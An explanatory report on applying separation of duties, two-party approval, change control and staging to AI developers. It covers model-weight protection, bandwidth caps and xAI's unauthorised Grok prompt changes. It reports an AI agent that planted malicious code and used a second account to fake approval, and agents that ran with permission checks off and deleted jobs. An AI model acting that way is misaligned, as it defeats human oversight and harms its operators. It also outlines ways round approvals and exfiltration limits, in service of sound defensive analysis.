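# Security controls applied to AI development and deployment: separation of duties, change control, staging and four-eyes approval

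## What the four controls are and what they correspond to in AI

Separation of duties, four-eyes approval, change control and staging are security controls that keep one person or one mistake from causing serious harm alone. Banks, armed forces and software operators relied on them long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers now use versions of all four, or face calls to use them. Some protect a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Others govern what surrounds the model, such as the servers that run it and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before the user's words. The rest apply to the decision to release a model.

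### The controls in ordinary use

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or system can complete it alone. In a bank, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. This is meant to prevent fraud, since a clerk who could do both could pay a friend and then adjust the books to match. The division applies to each payment, so the same clerk can enter payments in the morning and release payments in the afternoon, as long as she never releases one she entered. This makes the control practical for small teams, but the payment system has to record who entered and who released each payment.

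Four-eyes approval, also called two-person or two-party approval, requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect. The standard example is a missile that launches only when two officers each turn a key, which guards against a launch by one officer who is a saboteur or has been deceived. In a bank, the same clerk often provides both separation of duties, by releasing a payment that someone else prepared, and four-eyes approval, by checking it first. A clerk who releases payments without checking them still makes it harder for a colleague to steal alone and unnoticed, but she will not catch a wrong account number.

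Change control is a process for altering a system that people depend on, such as the software that runs a hospital's appointments. One person requests the change, another assesses it, and someone with authority approves it. The team then tests the change, records it and keeps a way to undo it. The harm it guards against is usually an honest mistake, in which an engineer alters one component and breaks another that she did not know relied on it.

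Staging means trying a change in a separate test environment before it reaches the live system. The appointments update would first run on a copy of the software with invented patients. Many operators add a canary release, in which they give the change to a small share of users first and extend it to more only if agreed measures, such as crashes or complaints, stay within limits. If not, they perform a rollback, which returns the live system to its previous version. Staging deals with errors that appear only when the software runs, which nobody would find by reading the change.

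### Where they come from

The two-key idea entered computer science through Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed it as one of eight design principles under the name "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited the observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses of the principle. That programs could hold keys was a technical detail then, but it matters more now that AI systems write and review code.

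Twelve years later, in April 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that brought in commercial practice. Specialists now call its scheme the Clark–Wilson model. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting about the paper that October, they complained that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for correct records. They proposed a policy that combined separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Well-formed transactions let staff alter data only through procedures that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. An audit trail is a log from which someone can reconstruct what happened. *Commercial Security*, a text on the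 Cambridge computer laboratory's website, illustrates separation of duties with a warehouse, where nobody who enters new stock into the system should also check stock out, since that person might be tempted to adjust both entries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since written these ideas up as numbered controls in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. Four of its entries are relevant here.

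- AC-5, separation of duties. The organisation writes down which duties it must divide and sets people's access rights to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit function, or they could open a door and wipe the log.
- AC-3(2), dual authorization, which is four-eyes approval for chosen commands. NIST gives insider threats as the reason, suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.
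- CM-3, change control. The organisation decides which types of change fall under the process, reviews each one, records the decision, keeps the records and monitors the whole. A change advisory board often does the approving.
- CM-4, impact analysis. Someone with the right skills works out what a change will do to security and privacy before it goes in. The enhancement CM-4(1) moves this analysis into a separate test environment.

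NIST leaves each organisation to specify which duties, commands and changes these entries cover, so a developer could comply fully with CM-3 and still leave the system prompt off its list of controlled changes.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems*, a companion volume to the catalogue, sets out minimum controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Basic access enforcement (AC-3) is in all three sets, but dual authorization is in none, so even an organisation with a high-impact system adopts it by choice. Separation of duties is in the moderate and high sets, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, another such copy, lists testing before implementation in the same two sets. It lists the automated mechanism that blocks a change until the approvals arrive only in the high set, so change control for lower-impact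 systems may depend on people remembering to ask for approval.

### How much a second check is worth

Suppose a change contains a fault and a reviewer misses it with probability *p*. If a second reviewer is just as good and their errors are independent of the first's, both miss the fault with probability *p*². When *p* is 10%, adding the second reviewer reduces the chance of missing the fault from 10% to 1%.

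Two reviewers are seldom that independent. They may have trained in the same team, follow the same checklist or read the same summary of the change, and then they tend to miss the same faults. This is correlated error. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss the fault is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Each reviewer gets a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so each score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both reviewers miss, so the chance of a double miss is the mean of that product. By the definition of covariance, this mean equals the product of their means, *p*², plus their covariance, which is *r* times the variance.

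With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the sum is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, one reviewer alone would let 100 through, two independent reviewers 10, and two half-correlated reviewers 55. The second reviewer still catches 90% of all faults, but she is there to catch the ones the first reviewer missed, and she catches only 45% of those. At *r* = 1 the sum reduces to *p*, because she misses every fault that the first reviewer missed.

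Two reviewers whose errors are independent can catch more faults than two better reviewers whose errors are correlated. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults and their errors correlate at 0.5, together they miss 2.6%. Two reviewers who each miss 10%, with no correlation, together miss 1%. The correlation can also be negative, if one reviewer is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then misses fewer faults than independent reviewers with the same individual miss rates. This is a reason to choose a second reviewer with a different background over a second copy of the first.

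The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same when a second reviewer is added, which is doubtful because people may check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too. With *r* at 0.5, if each reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to about 17%, the pair together misses 10%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone. The formula applies only to accidental faults. An attacker who knows both reviewers will pick faults that both overlook, and two colluding officers can defeat a two-key lock however attentive they are.

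Engineers in other fields call correlated error "common-cause failure". Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, give two examples in which a single event removed most of a system's layers of defence. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two, and only the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several of the backup batteries.

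The 1% and 5.5% figures are calculated from invented inputs and are not estimates for AI. Ee and colleagues note that engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware, which behaves predictably, while software failures tend to come from the design of the whole system. This makes it harder to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail. Without measured values for *p* and *r*, the formula gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

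### The counterparts in AI

In 2023, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined what developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could borrow from cybersecurity. They described three ways of organising defences: by the functions an organisation must perform, by the stages of a model's life, and by the methods of attackers. They also recommended that NIST or an industry body draw up an AI equivalent of SP 800-53, which lists over 1,000 controls in 20 families, because nothing comparable existed for frontier AI at the time. They took several measures from earlier guidance by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, including independent auditing, scaling up in increments, and a go/no-go decision before each major stage of development or deployment. These resemble separation of duties, staging and change control.

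Four AI practices line up with the four controls.

| Control | Familiar example | Main harm | NIST entry | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One clerk enters a payment, another releases it | Fraud | AC-5 | Independent evaluation: the assessor is not the builder |
| Four-eyes approval | Two officers turn two keys | Sabotage | AC-3(2) | Second signature for access to weights, system prompts and production systems |
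| Change control | A software update needs a request, an approval and a record | Error | CM-3 | Capability gate: no further step until safeguards are in place |
| Staging | The update runs on a test copy, then for a few users | Error that appears only in use | CM-4, CM-4(1) | Staged release: tests first, then successively larger groups of users |

Of the four controls, four-eyes approval has the closest match in AI. A rule that two engineers must approve changing a production (live) system or copying the model's weights works as it would at a bank.

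Independent evaluation is assessment of a model or developer by people who did not build the model and do not answer to those who did. A bank clerk who checks a payment can refuse to release it. An outside evaluator may check a model but have no power to stop its launch. The evaluator's report can still change what the developer, its customers or a regulator decide, but it provides protection only if someone acts on it.

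A capability gate is a rule that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, it may not be trained further, used or released until stated safeguards are in place. An early example is the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Ee and colleagues describe. It sorted models into at least four levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels, and attached safety measures to each. The third level covered models that could make bioterrorism or cyberattacks substantially easier, or that displayed limited autonomy. In ordinary change control, the board approves or rejects a change based on a description of it. No useful description of this kind exists for a new model, so the gate relies on measurements of what the finished model can do, and it can only be as good as those measurements. The gate is also weaker where one company sets the threshold, runs the tests and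 decides whether the model has crossed it, because without separation of duties nobody else holds the company to its rule.

Staged release opens a model to successively larger groups of users, with a decision between stages. Most of the testing for an appointments system can happen before any patient is involved. A general-purpose model is harder to test in advance because nobody can list everything people will use it for, which Ee and colleagues give as a reason why its capabilities and risks are difficult to identify in full. Part of the testing therefore happens on real users, so the control depends heavily on the decisions between stages.

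Ee and colleagues compared their frameworks with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The gaps they found included pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessment, which are the core of a capability gate. They also included monitoring and incident response after deployment, without which developers cannot tell when to stop a staged release.

### Six assumptions behind the controls

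The controls work in banks and missile silos because certain conditions hold there. Six of these conditions need checking before anyone relies on the same controls for AI, and the incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to all six.

1. **The control cannot be silently bypassed.** Saltzer and Schroeder made it a principle that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when people are most inclined to switch checks off. They were wary of relying on records to reveal a break-in afterwards, since a clever intruder can alter the records too. An AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps, adds another party that might find a way round.

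2. **The reviewer can read the change.** NIST spells this out for two-person approval of system changes, in control CM-5(4): both people must have the skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved. An engineer can read ten altered lines of code. She cannot read billions of altered weights, and watching the model's behaviour is an uncertain substitute. Ee and colleagues recount a 2016 experiment in which researchers showed graduate students a model that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was in fact detecting snow in the background, and fewer than half of the students worked that out.

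3. **The reviewer has time and errs independently.** Both halves come straight from the formula. If AI tools produce changes faster than people can read them, *p* rises. If the second reviewer is a model similar to the one that wrote the change, *r* probably rises as well, though by how much is an empirical matter.

4. **The test environment is safer than the live one.** NIST wants enough separation that nothing done in testing affects the live system. It also wants the test configuration to mirror the live one as far as practicable, so that the results carry over. For an appointments system these aims conflict only mildly. For an AI agent the conflict is sharper: a realistic test of what it can do to a network has to give it something like a network, and testers who want to see its full ability may remove the safeguards that ordinary users meet. The test may then be the most dangerous setting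 in which the model ever runs.

5. **A release can be withdrawn.** NIST has organisations keep previous versions of a system so that they can roll back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this in principle, by putting the old version back. It cannot recall weights that others have copied, or undo what users did with the model in the meantime. Ee and colleagues make a related point about nuclear power, where layered defence rests partly on the operator's ability to return the plant to a safe state by shutting it down. Once the weights have left the building there is no equivalent switch.

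6. **The assessor does not depend on the assessed.** Auditors lose their value when the people they audit control their pay, their access or their permission to publish. An evaluator of AI models needs the developer's cooperation for almost everything: early access to the model, enough time with it, and information about how it was built. A developer can grant all of this generously and still be in a position to withhold it next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be gentle even if nobody ever asks for it.

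## Two-party authorization for access to model weights

Two-party approval works for model weights with almost no changes, because the weights are a file and the threat is that one person, either an outside thief or an employee, copies it. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its two-party authorization in some detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Some of these protections limit what users can get the model to do, and the rest protect the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names two-party control as one of the main additions among more than 100 new security controls.

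### How a request works

An engineer at Anthropic who needs model weights, for example to trace a fault, first proves her identity with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. She then states why she needs access. A second person must authorise the request when she makes it, so she cannot collect approvals in advance. If that person agrees, the system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically. Anthropic also logs security events centrally, analyses them by machine and monitors access to the weights. It says two-party control makes this monitoring more manageable, presumably because few people have access at any moment and a session with no matching request stands out.

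The request system is only useful if engineers have no other way to reach the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), combined multi-party approval with an end to permanent high-privilege access and mandatory review of production code. Code review is needed because production software constantly handles the weights, and an engineer who could change that software without a second person's approval could make it copy the weights elsewhere without filing a request. By May 2025, Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and cryptographic signatures for every change.

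The approver judges the engineer's stated reason for requesting access. Anthropic does not describe the approver monitoring what the engineer does after gaining access. Reviewing the reason is enough to stop a thief who has taken over an engineer's account if the thief cannot explain the request, or if the real account holder is nearby and denies making it. It protects much less against an engineer who has a genuine task and copies the weights while doing it.

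The approver also has to be a different person, not just a different account. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested AI agents with internet access and their normal safeguards off. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company report of the same name, describes the incident. Giving each employee a physical key makes this trick harder, as does Anthropic's rule that only devices it manages may log in to systems containing weights.

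### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are very large, which gives defenders an advantage they lack when protecting passwords or account numbers. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. If the network limits how fast data can leave, a thief who has got past every other control still needs a long time to copy the weights out.

The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the permitted rate. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it out at 100 megabits per second takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The table also gives the share of the file that would leave during one approved session, assuming sessions last eight hours.

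| Cap on outbound data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Share that leaves in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 18% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.8% |

These inputs are invented, because Anthropic gave no figure when it announced its cap in 2025 and called the control preliminary, but they show how the cap and the time limit on access support each other. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy all the weights in one morning with a single approval. At 100 megabits per second, the thief would need six approved sessions, each of which requires a separate reason and could be refused.

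A bandwidth cap delays the theft of model weights, which helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. A 44-hour transfer that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday afternoon, before the working week begins. Anthropic says its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. It also says it expects to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it had not reached them in May 2025.

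The arithmetic also assumes one exit and a fixed file size. A thief who finds ten exits with separate caps of 100 megabits finishes in 4.4 hours, so the cap has to apply to all of them together. Storing each number at half the precision halves the file, though it makes the model somewhat worse. A thief who carries a disk out of the building avoids the network. The developer also cannot set the cap at zero, because a working model has to send its answers out.

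### Which thieves and which insiders

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, state hackers who attack widely with known methods, and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. It does not cover states that single out Anthropic, or sophisticated insiders. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access.

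Anyone entitled to request access under two-party control is therefore a sophisticated insider, whatever their skill. Missile launch officers have separate keys to stop a rogue officer, who is authorized to be there. Anthropic uses the same mechanism but claims protection only against people who are not entitled to request access. Requiring a second signature may well stop some dishonest engineers and probably deters others, but the company does not rely on it for that.

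Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its updates page, Anthropic changed a footnote on 14 May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the change excluded the insiders who matter most for two-party authorization.

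The usual measure of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks for each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Each level defends against a stronger attacker than the last. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as defence for a priority target of a nation state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements, requires security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

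SL3 is the lowest level on this scale that includes insiders, so it is the first at which requiring a second person's approval protects against a named type of attacker and does more than back up a password. ASL-3 belongs to a different scale despite its similar name, and it seems to require less protection against insiders. Two approvals cannot be sufficient at SL4 and SL5, because a state agency could recruit two employees or break into the system that records the approvals.

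Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and says the specifics may change. Earlier editions listed required controls, which Anthropic came to find too rigid. Under the current wording, it could replace two-party approval with something it judged at least as robust. The policy addresses the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out, but in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers ensure that even malicious employees with the fullest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The necessary restrictions would probably have to bind the chief executive too. The policy also recommends security roughly at SL4 for that stage. Anthropic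 says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. This would begin to cover what an engineer does after a second person approves access. The company has also built a prototype of its main workflows on an isolated network and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

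### Access without a signature

A bank can require a second signature on every large payment because large payments are fairly rare, but model weights are in constant use. Training jobs write them, test jobs load them, and the servers that answer customers hold copies in memory. Nobody could approve each of these operations by hand, so programs have standing access and people have to request approval. As more researchers and automated jobs need the weights, a larger share of access bypasses the second approval, and the security of the weights depends more on code review. More requests also mean more routine approvals, and an approver who says yes by habit adds little protection beyond requiring an attacker to compromise a second account.

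One remedy is to reduce the number of people who need access to the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that work without direct access to them. Another is to keep the weights in few places, because an approval system that guards the central store cannot control access to a copy on a laptop. The speaker in *Security* noted that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and expected the weights to move back to data centres.

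AI agents complicate this further, since an employee can pass access on to them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and learned of them only from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. The incident involved deleted jobs, not stolen weights, but requiring a second person to approve the employee's access would not have covered what the agents did with it.

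Some thefts do not involve the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. They could use the models but not copy the weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. The techniques behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. RAND, in a later report that extends its security levels to such know-how, points out that developers can centralise weights, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

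Even when two-party authorization works perfectly, it only controls who can access the weights, not whether the model is safe. Two honest engineers can approve the transfer of a dangerous model to a live server because neither can tell from the weights that it is dangerous. The control stops being useful once the weights are published, since people no longer need the developer's approval to access them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, explains that anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further.

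### Outside checks

Anthropic says outside auditors examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several security certifications that required audits, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. Well-designed controls can still fail in use, for instance if staff can bypass them, and in May 2025 the company listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks. Neither its ASL-3 report nor the commentary on the August 2026 risk report cites a published independent result on whether two-party authorization works as described.

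In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a related control, Anthropic's internal monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This suggests that a similar test of two-party authorization might also find vulnerabilities.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post based only on public documents, argues that the corporate espionage teams that Anthropic's security standard must defend against include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run cloud data centres, and Anthropic's internal approval system does not obviously bind the staff who control the machines. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including multi-party code review and defences against insiders. The post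 is not an audit and does not show that anyone at a cloud provider could take the weights.

Anthropic's rules seldom require outside review of its risk reports. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a third party must review a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company deems the report significantly redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, may request a review at other times. thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and urges it to do so next time.

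Redaction limits what readers can check, though a list of exceptions would also help a thief. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic withheld part of a note on two-party control. The August report lists ten controls, including two-party approval, and withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which.

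## The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

Someone can change what a chatbot tells the public by altering a few sentences of its system prompt, without stealing its weights. This happened to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into replies to questions about other subjects, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours, that many were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

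xAI posted its explanation on the evening of 15 May, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies, and that its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It did not publish the altered wording or explain how the change got past the review.

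xAI did not name anyone either. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee, which xAI implied in its statement but did not say outright. Grok also posted a reply blaming a "rogue employee", but that is not evidence, since a chatbot can produce a plausible story about its maker without any record of what happened.

### What became of the remedies

xAI announced three measures:

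- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI published the prompts within days, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, still showed the collection a year after its creation. The public copy did not always match the live prompt, however. In July 2025, xAI blamed a new outburst on instructions that had never appeared in the published history. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called the manual process for updating the collection inadequate and urged xAI to make it automatic. The online post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives a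 later example: xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August and published them only afterwards.

Publishing prompts manually is an especially weak safeguard against unauthorised changes, the problem xAI was trying to fix, because an employee who evades review has no reason to copy the change to GitHub. An automatic feed from the live system would show the change, but only after it had taken effect.

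It is harder to establish what happened to the second measure. On 21 July 2025, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of both houses of Congress asked xAI which checks it had enacted and requested an answer by 11 August. No public answer has come to light. There is also no known public confirmation that xAI set up the monitoring team, but the July incident gives some indication of how well its monitoring worked.

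### The incidents of February and July

The May change was the second unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should".

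The public caught the February change after it had gone live, but one employee had still been able to rewrite the instructions of a widely used product alone. Either xAI had no review process for prompts at that point, or it had one that an employee could ignore. By May it certainly had one, and someone bypassed it.

xAI gave a different cause for the July incident. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into the Grok bot brought back instructions that xAI had retired. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The lawmakers wrote in their letter that it repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. According to the company's apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before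 xAI disabled the bot.

Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, so even if staff noticed only at noon, about three more hours passed before the shutdown. A monitoring team that could switch the bot off on its own authority should have been faster. Either the team did not exist yet, did not see the posts, or had to wait for someone else's decision.

Each of the three measures would have helped with some of these incidents and not others.

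| Measure | February: employee adds an instruction | May: someone gets round the review | July: code update restores old instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Users could already see the prompt, and caught the change | Little help unless publication is automatic | No help: the public copy lacked the lines |
| Second approval that nobody can skip | Would have stopped it if the approver objected | Would have stopped it unless the approver agreed | Would have helped only if it covered the code and the reviewer foresaw the effect |
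| Round-the-clock monitoring | Little help: a missing source is hard to notice | Could have shortened it | Could have shortened it, but the update ran for 16 hours |

Reading the July instructions might not have been enough to catch the fault. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging, which a reviewer could easily have approved. xAI identified the lines responsible only through experiments, including ablations (removing parts and observing what changes). Staging would have suited this fault better, because xAI could have run the update on a test copy, fed it a sample of extremist posts and read the replies.

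Accounts also differ on how much the instructions explain the posts. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told a different group of lawmakers that the posts came from the code update and not from the underlying model, Jewish Insider reports. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, objected that a small change to the prompt does not make other companies' models produce such output. They could both be right, since the update may have triggered the posts while the model's safeguards were too weak to prevent them. If so, xAI needed stricter control of its prompt than a developer with a more robust model.

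### Reviews that the system enforces

A company can tell staff to get a colleague's approval before changing the prompt and rely on them to do so, but an employee in a hurry can break that rule by accident. It can also build the live system to reject any change without a recorded approval. An employee would then need a technical flaw, a special permission or an accomplice to get around the review.

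Google enforces review in the second way on Borg, the system that runs programs across its data centres. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process.

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the source code into a program and signs a certificate stating which code it used. Any later alteration to the program invalidates the signature.
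3. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against a written policy for that service. By default, both the code and its settings must come from the store of submitted changes, which generally means that someone has reviewed them.
4. If the program passes, Borg starts it and issues the cryptographic credentials it needs to identify itself to other services. If it fails, Borg refuses to start it, even when the person asking is otherwise entitled to run programs.

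Changing the policy also requires review, so an engineer cannot loosen it first on their own. Another check runs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any program that no longer complies.

A system prompt is much like the settings in the third step, so the same check could cover it, but only if the prompt reached the live system as part of a deployment. If the bot instead read its prompt from a database, staff could edit the prompt there without a deployment, and the check would not run. xAI has not said which arrangement it used.

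A developer that copied Google's system would also need to change what it protects. The system is mainly meant to stop a malicious insider from running a program that reads user data, according to Google's *Protecting programmatic access to user* (2019), and services without access to sensitive data may follow laxer rules. A chatbot's prompt may involve no private data but still affect what millions of people read. Google also exempts machine-learning code that engineers revise repeatedly from human review before each deployment, because such review is impractical, and relies on other controls instead.

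Google has carried the main ideas into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels of control over source code. At the third level, the code store enforces the technical rules the organisation has chosen. The fourth adds two-party review, which requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the version of the code from which a company makes its releases. The fourth level was new at the time of the Grok incident. In April, SLSA (2025) listed it among changes made or proposed to a draft.

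At the fourth level, approval applies only to the final version, so an author who adds a line after the review needs a new approval. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The code store must clearly show reviewers how the change will alter the text. Organisations may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between stores, if no single person can influence its identity or code. An AI agent that takes instructions from one employee would not seem to qualify, which matters as companies let AI write more of their software.

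A company needs both SLSA's two-party rule, which covers what enters the code store, and Google's check, which covers what runs. Without Google's check, someone with access to the live servers can edit the prompt there, and without the two-party rule, the system will run a change that one person wrote and approved alone.

Prompts suit this kind of control better than weights do because a reviewer can read them. The February instruction was a single plain sentence, and members of the public recognised the problem as soon as they saw it. The May change was probably as easy to read, since xAI describes it as an order to give a particular political response. By xAI's account, the company had the right control for both the prompt and the threat but failed to enforce it.

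### Emergency bypass

Strictly enforcing a second approval can prolong an outage, for example when a service fails at 3 a.m. and only one engineer is awake. Google therefore lets a developer override the check with an emergency flag. The developer must write a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service, and the daily check still looks for programs started this way. Google sells a similar feature to cloud customers under the name "breakglass". Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that the audit log marks each such deployment so that an incident team can review it.

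The bypass replaces prevention with rapid detection, so its security depends on who receives the alert. The alert adds little if it goes only to the person who used the bypass or to someone who reports to them. NIST's advice to separate those who administer access from those who administer the audit log applies here too.

"Circumvented" could mean that someone at xAI misused an emergency route, edited the live prompt directly, approved their own change or used a colleague's account. Each needs a different fix, so outsiders cannot judge whether the promised checks were the right ones without knowing which happened.

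In an emergency, a developer could safely let one person restore a chatbot's old prompt or switch the bot off, without letting that person write a new prompt alone. The usual emergency is that a new prompt produces bad replies, and the quickest remedy is to roll back to the previous one, which two people have already approved.

### Who approves, and what the approval covers

A second approval is a much weaker safeguard when the approver answers to the person asking, because the approver may lose their job for refusing. An engineer who would reject a colleague's political instruction might accept the same instruction from an executive, and the system would record two valid approvals. Approval by someone outside the requester's line of management would help, but a company with a dominant owner may have no such person.

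xAI never said who made the May change. This matters because an enforced second approval would probably have stopped a junior employee but might not have stopped someone senior. Lawmakers raised the same issue about the version of Grok that xAI sells to the US government. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, they asked the Pentagon whether it had independently verified that Musk could not alter that version on his own.

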